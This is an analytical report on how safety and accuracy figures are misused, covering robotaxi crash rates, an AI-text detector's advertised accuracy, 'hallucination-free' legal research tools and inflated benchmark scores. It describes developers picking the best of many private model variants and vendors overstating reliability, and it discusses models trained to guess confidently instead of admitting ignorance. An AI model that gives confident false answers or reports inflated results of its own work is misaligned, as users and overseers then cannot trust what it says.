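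Raifman's calculation also mixes units. If two cars collide and someone dies, the national figure divides one death by the miles of both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, Raifman's calculation divides the death by Waymo's miles alone. The IIHS data avoid this by counting each vehicle in a fatal crash. For human drivers in Waymo's cities, that count is about 2.2 per 100 million miles off freeways. Waymo's two in 127 million miles come to about 1.6 per 100 million. Waymo then looks better than human drivers instead of worse, but two crashes are too few to support either conclusion.

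Raifman and Koopman say that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a clear answer, and Victor agrees. Zipper still objects that Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo says that counting serious injuries alone could make a system look safe if it killed people instead of injuring them. This is a good reason to include deaths, but the combined figure can't show what happens to deaths specifically. If both fatal crashes are in Waymo's data, they account for two of its three serious crashes.

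### The case that the question is still open

Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued more broadly in Bloomberg that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a similar trip with a human driver. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that Waymo controlled what it released. Liu also thought it unfair to compare slow city driving with human driving in general.

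The IIHS study appeared six months later and answers part of this. Its researchers did not work for Waymo, and they left freeways out of the human data. Zipper's claim is now hard to defend for Waymo's crashes of all severities, but he still has a point about deaths and about other companies.

His article also raises the problem of software updates. Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on many versions of its software, and Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo says that it tests each major update, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are reasonable. The record is good evidence about the service so far, but it can't show that future versions of the software will be as safe.

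Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, objects that safety figures leave out the remote workers who help the cars. She wrote that "it is not enough to claim your car is safe" without describing this "human babysitting". Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice. The finding doesn't show the public how often the cars need help. The crash rates describe the service that passengers and other road users experience, which includes the remote workers. They are weaker evidence of what the software could do alone or with fewer helpers per car.

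Zipper also argues that safer cars could cause more crashes in total if they lead to more driving. If robotaxis were 20% safer per mile but total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. Waymo replies that because it reduces crashes by more than 80%, total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This mistake weakens Waymo's own case, because if each mile has a fifth of the crashes, driving would have to grow to five times its current level, an increase of 400%.

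Streetsblog USA (2026) objected to the baseline itself, calling the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS results. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives better than a careful person. But it's the right baseline for asking what would happen if robotaxis replaced typical driving.

### Small fleets in 2015 and 2026

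Critics' figures are least reliable when a fleet is small. In October 2015, The Robot Report wrote that self-driving cars had "a crash rate nearly five times" that of conventional ones. The figure came from a University of Michigan study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, which counted 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles, nearly all by Google's cars. Self-driving cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for conventional vehicles, according to TechYes' *Study suggests self-driving cars crash more, but it doesn't mean much* (2015).

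The figure of 1.9 covered only reported crashes. After Schoettle and Sivak adjusted for unreported crashes, the human rate rose to 4.1 and the ratio fell to about 2.2. They warned that the confidence intervals for the two rates overlapped. The self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the 11 crashes. Schoettle told NBC that one might conclude self-driving cars were more dangerous, "but I don't think the data actually show[s] that" (The Next Web, 2015).

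The comparison may also have mixed units. Waymo points out on its data hub that the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. The Michigan study's 1.9 appears to be a count of crashes. If so, counting vehicles would raise the adjusted human rate from 4.1 to about 7.3, which is close to the self-driving rate of 9.1.

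A few months later, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) reached the opposite conclusion in a study that Google commissioned. Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports the study's rates as 3.2 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.2 for conventional ones. The two studies had almost the same rate for human drivers, so they differed mainly in which self-driving crashes they counted. A rate of 3.2 over Google's 1.3 million miles implies only about four crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles. The figure favorable to Google was therefore no more conclusive than the unfavorable one. VTTI warned that the low mileage made the self-driving rates uncertain.

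Injury law firms have since repeated the 9.1 and 4.1 figures on their websites. These firms may gain clients if people think self-driving cars are dangerous, but the more basic problem is that the figures describe a small fleet of test cars from more than a decade ago.

A recent claim about Tesla has similar problems. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an investor newsletter article published on November 24, used federal crash reports to argue that Tesla's safety record was getting worse. Investors who bet against Tesla could profit from this claim, but the free part of the article discloses no financial position in the company.

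The newsletter counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles by Tesla's robotaxis up to September 2026, or about 12 per million miles. As with Waymo, this raw rate isn't comparable with the rate of police-reported human crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS study, ordinary drivers would have had about eight police-reported crashes over those miles. Tesla's robotaxis would be worse than human drivers if more than about eight of the 24 crashes were serious enough to report to police. That is quite possible, but the count alone doesn't show it.

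The comparison with Waymo is more worrying for Tesla. Waymo's unfiltered crash rate was 7.45 per million miles when companies had to report even trivial damage. Tesla's is higher, even though the rules now exclude many minor crashes. The newsletter also found five Tesla crashes in which a remote worker was driving the car, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

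The newsletter's evidence about FSD with a human driver is harder to interpret. Airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. The newsletter says that crashes grew faster than mileage. It also notes that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42%. At the crash rates in Tesla's 2025 data, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%. A larger rise would need another explanation, such as worse software, less attentive drivers or more complete reporting.

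## Accuracy and hallucination claims for AI products

Companies that sell software for reading or writing text usually advertise its score on a test. A company can quote that score accurately and still mislead customers who use the product for tasks the test didn't cover.

### A 98% score from academic abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Until June 2024 it advertised the program as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, and said the program's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia. For about a year it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

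The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in its *Complaint* that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published the results.

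Workado applied the 98.3% score for academic text to marketing copy, essays and the output of other AI programs, such as Claude and Bard. The source of that score also reported that the students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5% and that the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The agency's publicity then simplified the figures in the other direction. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its accuracy on all texts. If half the texts in the students' test were human-written and half AI-written, and both figures came from the same run, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The complaint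 is more careful and compares the product to a coin toss only for AI-written text.

### False accusations and base rates

Even a real 98% accuracy rate would have been less reassuring than it sounds. If a detector flags 98% of AI-written texts (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of human-written ones (its specificity), and a university uses it on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 5%, it will on average flag 49 of the 50 AI-written essays and 19 of the 950 human-written ones. About 28% of the flagged essays would then be the work of people.

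1. AI wrote 50 essays, and the detector flags 49 of them.
2. People wrote the other 950, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them, or 19.
3. The detector flags 68 essays in total, and 19 of those, or 28%, are by people.

If b is the share of texts written by AI (the base rate), the share of flagged texts that are human is:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − b) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − b) + sensitivity × b]

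The table shows how this share changes with the base rate. The last column uses the detection rate of 53.2% and the estimated clearance rate of 96% for Workado's model on non-academic text.

| Share of texts written by AI | Human share of flagged texts, advertised detector | Human share of flagged texts, model on non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 7% |
| 20% | 8% | 24% |
| 5% | 28% | 60% |
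| 1% | 67% | 89% |

If AI writes 5% of essays, a flag from a detector as accurate as advertised means a 72% chance that AI wrote the essay. That could justify a conversation with the student, but it's weak grounds for a punishment. Workado told customers that AI-detected writing could affect how professors grade essays. It also presented false alarms as a selling point, saying that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

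Many of Workado's customers were marketers checking text they knew an AI had written. For them, the base rate of AI text was high and false accusations mattered less. But the detector missed nearly half of AI-written texts, which could lead them to conclude wrongly that their copy would pass as human.

An AI-text detector's overall accuracy depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that AI wrote. If AI wrote 5% of the essays in a test, a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. Sellers should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity separately, measured on the kind of text their customers will submit.

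### What the FTC ordered

The FTC gave final approval to a settlement with Workado in August 2025. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid nothing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC says the final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also email customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. Each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

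The record-keeping terms address the original mistake more directly. The FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to keep documents explaining why its test data suit the product's expected uses. Workado must also keep any tests or complaints that contradict its claims, so the FTC can ask to see unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

Customers may not get to see the evidence behind accuracy claims. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a further duty for the company to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order refers to a provision with a similar name but doesn't contain that provision, and the FTC's summary of the final terms doesn't mention the duty.

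### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Unlike Workado, which used a number from the wrong test, companies that sell legal research tools made a claim that no published test supported. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's own content. A hallucination, loosely, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

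Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This should reduce fabricated information, but the search can return the wrong documents. Even when it returns the right ones, the model can misinterpret them.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the tools with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand, marking an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They marked it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority.

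| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and from about 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Westlaw's tool produced one answer in which Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

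The reported percentages depend on labels that were hard to assign. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. Magesh and colleagues call this substantial agreement, and it is good for legal analysis, but it means two careful lawyers would label about one answer in seven differently.

Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. But they gave GPT-4 no legal database and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction made its answers easier to compare, but it probably also made GPT-4 guess more, which would have made the legal tools look better by comparison.

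### The vendors' objections

The first version of the Stanford study left out Westlaw's main research tool and instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and articles. Thomson Reuters said that this was the wrong product for the questions, and others agreed, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The complaint was fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the criticism, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

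Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included question types the company rarely or never saw. Some of the 202 questions were unusual, including 22 that rested on a false premise and 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. But even if Westlaw's tool had failed all 52, its accuracy on the other 150 would have been at most 57%.

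Differences in the difficulty of ordinary legal questions, or in how the answers were graded, might explain the rest. Thomson Reuters said that two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, which is a sound procedure, but it did not define an accurate answer or provide test results that outsiders could check. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions to find out whether RAG had solved hallucination, and wrote that their rate was not an unbiased estimate for all legal queries. The study is therefore fair evidence against the claim "hallucination-free", but not proof that one in three of a typical lawyer's searches goes wrong.

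LexisNexis objected to the study's definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer told LawSites that the study had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. The company's promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. To test what this guaranteed, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It named an opinion that was supposedly one of his most notable and cited a real case by another judge. The citation was sound under the narrower definition, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still have been wrong.

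Thomson Reuters also used "hallucination" in more than one way. One executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", then talked about made-up cases and statutes. Invented cases may well have become rare in Westlaw's answers while misread ones remained common. A customer who heard only "nearly zero" could not have known that the claim might exclude misread cases.

LexisNexis also used the study as advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at "more than three times the rate" of Thomson Reuters's tool. That was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but the rate was about 1.5 times that of Westlaw's main tool, which the researchers tested later. The company did acknowledge that the study wasn't a true head-to-head comparison.

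### Newer legal tools

Both vendors have since replaced the products in the study. LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the old one, and said it fixed many of the problems. In *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the legal technology site LLRX urged caution about the results because they describe older products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, still repeats the study's range of 17% to 33% without giving the age of the tests.

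Newer software isn't always more reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's newer product. The brief cited only real authorities, so a check for invented cases would not have caught these errors, but a single brief is not evidence of how often they occur.

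A more recent test had better results but left out the largest companies. *VLAIR*, by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested four products on 200 legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. On the questions they could answer, the three specialist legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal tools were better than ChatGPT at citing good sources.

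Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in Vals AI's study of legal research products. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent, and lets vendors withdraw before publication. It says some vendors had signed up for a test of legal research and dropped out when it became a separate study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The missing companies may have had good reasons, but letting vendors withdraw before publication can produce a flattering selection of products. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant was its customer.

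The two studies treated long answers differently. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a single error, which penalises length. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. Westlaw's hallucination rate per answer was twice Lexis's, but if every word in a product's answers carried the same risk, its error rate per word would be only about a third higher. In the Vals AI test, practising lawyers scored lower overall than all four products, partly because their short answers omitted points graders were looking for.

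Thomson Reuters now publishes results from its own benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks and judged its answer better than the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of them. CoCounsel took less than eight minutes per task, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer.

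The post gives the number of tasks and identifies who reviewed them, and the time saved is impressive even if a lawyer then spends an hour checking. But the company that sells the product also designed the test. With only 50 tasks, the true share of answers better than the reference could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. The post doesn't separate the other 60% or so into answers that matched the reference and answers that were worse, and it gives no error rate for the product.

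However, Alexander accepts a point the vendors resisted in 2024, that a real case cited for something it doesn't support can be more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. Thomson Reuters now counts such errors in its own tests, and publishing that count would answer the main question the Stanford study left open.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation. His office said the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about how safe the product was.

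The settlement included no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises a hallucination rate, it must now explain what the rate means and how the company calculated it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. Since the attorney general did not publish a competing error rate, outsiders can't tell from the settlement which side was right.

By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per output, a clinician would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. The company could share the work among many clinicians or let software do most of it, but software that misses severe errors would make the rate look too low.

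The reported rate also depends on what counts as "severe". Giving the wrong dose in a summary is clearly a severe error, but leaving out an old allergy might count as severe, minor or not a hallucination at all. A hospital could accept a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the first kind of error and still want to know how common the others are.

### What a hallucination rate can mean

Measuring a hallucination rate per answer instead of per statement can change it more than updating the software does. Errors add up over the statements in an answer, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If 2% of a model's statements are false, independently of each other, about 33% of answers with 20 statements contain at least one error.

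Some studies count citations instead. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a person checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong but only 14.8% of the laws. A model's overall error rate therefore depends on how often it cites each. At these error rates, a model that cites nine laws for every precedent would get 20% of its citations wrong, and one that cites both equally often would get 41% wrong.

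Access to documents also affects error rates. In the same study, models made fewer errors when the researchers included relevant law in the prompt. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions. *Introducing SimpleQA* reports results for models that could not browse the web, so its scores mainly measure what a model retained from training. They may be weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot is when it looks things up before answering. A score obtained with web search is also weak evidence of the same model's accuracy when a customer turns search off.

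Difficult questions produce higher hallucination rates than ordinary ones, which was part of the dispute between Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers. A buyer who wants to know how often the product will fail in daily use needs results from ordinary questions, while a developer looking for weaknesses learns more from hard ones. Usually only the vendor knows what customers ask.

The base-rate problem also applies to grading. Many developers use another language model to check answers because human experts are slow and expensive. Suppose 2% of statements are false, and the grading model flags 95% of the false statements but also 5% of the true ones. The measured hallucination rate would be 6.8%, more than three times the actual rate. A more lenient grader that flagged half of the false statements and none of the true ones would give a rate of 1%. Developers who use a model as the grader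 should therefore have people check a random sample of its decisions, including the answers it accepted.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had almost the same hallucination rate per question, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved its rate by giving incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Its complete answers were wrong about twice as often as Lexis+ AI's.

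Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. For example, a model that has no idea of someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess when they don't know the answer.

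The paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, also explains how models come to make factual errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can teach the model to abstain, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product.

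OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares the SimpleQA results of two of the company's models from that year. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it made almost three times as many errors per question. The gap in error rates was much smaller among the questions each model tried to answer, and the newer model still got more of those wrong than right.

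As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to put the newer model ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of one point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both, but it would have no commercial value.

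OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a measure on which its new model looked much better than its old one. The argument for counting errors separately doesn't depend on that motive, and OpenAI published the unflattering accuracy figure next to the error rate. How heavily to penalise errors depends on the use. Someone brainstorming shop names loses little from a bad suggestion, while a lawyer may prefer ten refusals to one false citation in a brief.

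## Benchmark scores: repeated attempts and the best result

A developer can raise its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, by making many attempts and reporting the best result. Even if the reported score is accurate, the best of several results is usually partly due to luck, so the model would probably do worse on new, similar tasks.

### How much the best attempt exaggerates

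Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of them. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score from the true rate, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percentage points

If a developer tests 10 equally good variants of the model, each on its own 500 questions, the best score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, as in the earlier example of the ten hospitals. That is about 3 points, so the developer could report 73% for a model whose true rate is 70%. Each additional variant raises the expected best score by less. The best score would be about 5 points too high with 100 variants and about 7 points too high with 1,000.

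In practice, all the variants usually answer the same questions, which reduces the exaggeration. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. If a benchmark happens to contain easy questions, every variant benefits, so choosing the best variant doesn't add to that advantage.

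For example, suppose each variant always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average is still 70%, but only those 100 can change its score from one run to the next. The standard error between runs is 1 point, so the best of ten is about 1.5 points too high instead of 3.

Different models find different questions hard, so the chance errors in their scores are less correlated. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about equal to the variance of one model's score, half what it would be if the scores were independent. By this rule of thumb, the best score among ten equally good models would be about 2.2 points too high.

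Developers who run a test many times could average the results instead of choosing the best. HumanEval is a programming benchmark with 164 questions. If two models each solve about half of them, and researchers ignore that both answered the same questions, the scores must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. According to Wang, comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

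### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

Arena let developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 pairings from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main ranking shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main ranking. According to the conference version of the paper, the company with 27 variants then released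 one model, which ranked second.

The size of the advantage is disputed, partly because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Singh and colleagues write in a summary of their findings that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains came from simulated variants whose spread in quality the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would fade as new votes came in.

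The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than these figures suggest. With 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for this case, but their approximation somewhat overstates the effect.

Most of the larger gains come from real differences between variants. If the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only about 4 would be luck. This supports LMArena's argument that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. But a company that tests 27 variants on real voters has an advantage over a rival that submits only one model, because it can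 choose the variant those voters like best. The winning variant may also be better at pleasing Arena's voters than at other work.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with identical models. That is true, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

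The parties also dispute whether access was fair. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect only some developers knew about private testing. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the ranking, and the paper discloses that they had submitted models to LMArena.

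Training for the test may matter more than picking the best result. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which they describe as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would improve as much when judged by human voters.

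Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still lets developers test several private variants, see the results and withdraw models. But if a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes aren't inflated by the luck that helped the variant win, but if Arena keeps the old votes in the average, an equal number of new ones would only halve the exaggeration. The policy doesn't require Arena to publish how many variants a developer tried.

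A developer can also choose a different variant for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score reported this way could be correct even though no single model had achieved them all.

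### The winner's curse in public rankings

Luck inflates the top score in a ranking even if every developer submits only one model and reports its score honestly. The leader is more likely than other models to have had good luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

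In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect by repeatedly ranking the same models on random samples of a benchmark's tasks.

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on them.
2. Take the winner's score on this sample and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because chance has more effect on a small sample than on the full benchmark.

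The paper covers 14 benchmarks from five families: SWE-bench (software engineering), Tau2-Bench (customer service), LiveBench, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. The top score on each benchmark was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than 1 point on seven of them. The largest correction was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction removed most of the exaggeration, reducing the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

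The table shows five of the top seven entries as of February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each entry combines a model with an agent program that lets it read and edit code. The last column gives the range that contained the entry's rank in at least 80% of the random samples.

| Agent program and model | Reported score | Corrected score | Likely ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
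| live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus (medium) | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1 to 7 |
| live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2 to 13 |
| mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus (high) | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3 to 16 |

The names identify the model and the agent program, and sometimes the model's effort setting. They omit how many versions each team tried first and how much computing each attempt took. These details could matter more than the correction for luck. Claude 4.5 Opus appears three times, with scores that differ by up to 2.4 points.

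Xu and colleagues propose that rankings show corrected scores and likely ranks, and group models into tiers when the data can't separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries would share the top tier. Adding tasks also reduces the exaggeration, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Their correction can't account for variants that developers tested privately and never submitted, because it uses only the results in the ranking.

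The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated exaggeration of 0.9 points. Any one of the seven could easily have been luck. But a series of small rises can still add up to real progress, because the first and last records are both somewhat inflated, and much of that inflation cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Picking the best result therefore casts doubt on narrow leads between models, but it can't explain the gains of tens of points that models made on many benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. In the 500-question example, even the best score from 1,000 equally good variants would be only about 7 points too high. Training on the test questions could produce larger false gains, but that is a different problem and would need separate evidence.

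### Success once or every time

Developers sometimes give a model several tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds, a measure known as pass@k for k tries. A stricter measure requires every try to succeed. If p is the chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the two rates are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task on any given try would solve more than 99.9% of tasks at least once in eight tries, but only about 6% of them all eight times. A developer could say that this agent can solve practically every task, and a critic could say that the same agent fails to solve 94% of them reliably.

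However, tries at the same task are rarely independent. A model may always solve some tasks and never solve others. All three models in this table succeed on 70% of single tries.

| Model | At least one success in 8 tries | Success in all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 99.99% | 6% |
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never solves 20%, even chance on 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never solves 30% | 70% | 70% |

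The formulas can therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between the lenient and strict measures. Developers and critics should report the results of running each task several times, rather than calculating either measure from an average.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds suits work where an easy, reliable check can identify the successful attempt, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It is a poor guide to legal advice, because a client who receives eight different answers may not know which is right. Requiring every attempt to succeed suits an agent that must repeat a task unsupervised and can do serious harm if it fails once. For someone who asks one question and uses one answer, the success rate on a single attempt is the most relevant measure.

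Developers can also use repeated tries for majority voting, in which they run the model several times on each question and submit the most common answer. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of nine independent tries will be right about 90% of the time. If its chance is only 40%, voting lowers that to about 27%.

Voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a customer can use it too, with about nine times as much computation. A score based on voting fairly describes a product that includes voting, but it's misleading when compared with a rival's single-try score unless the developer states the difference.

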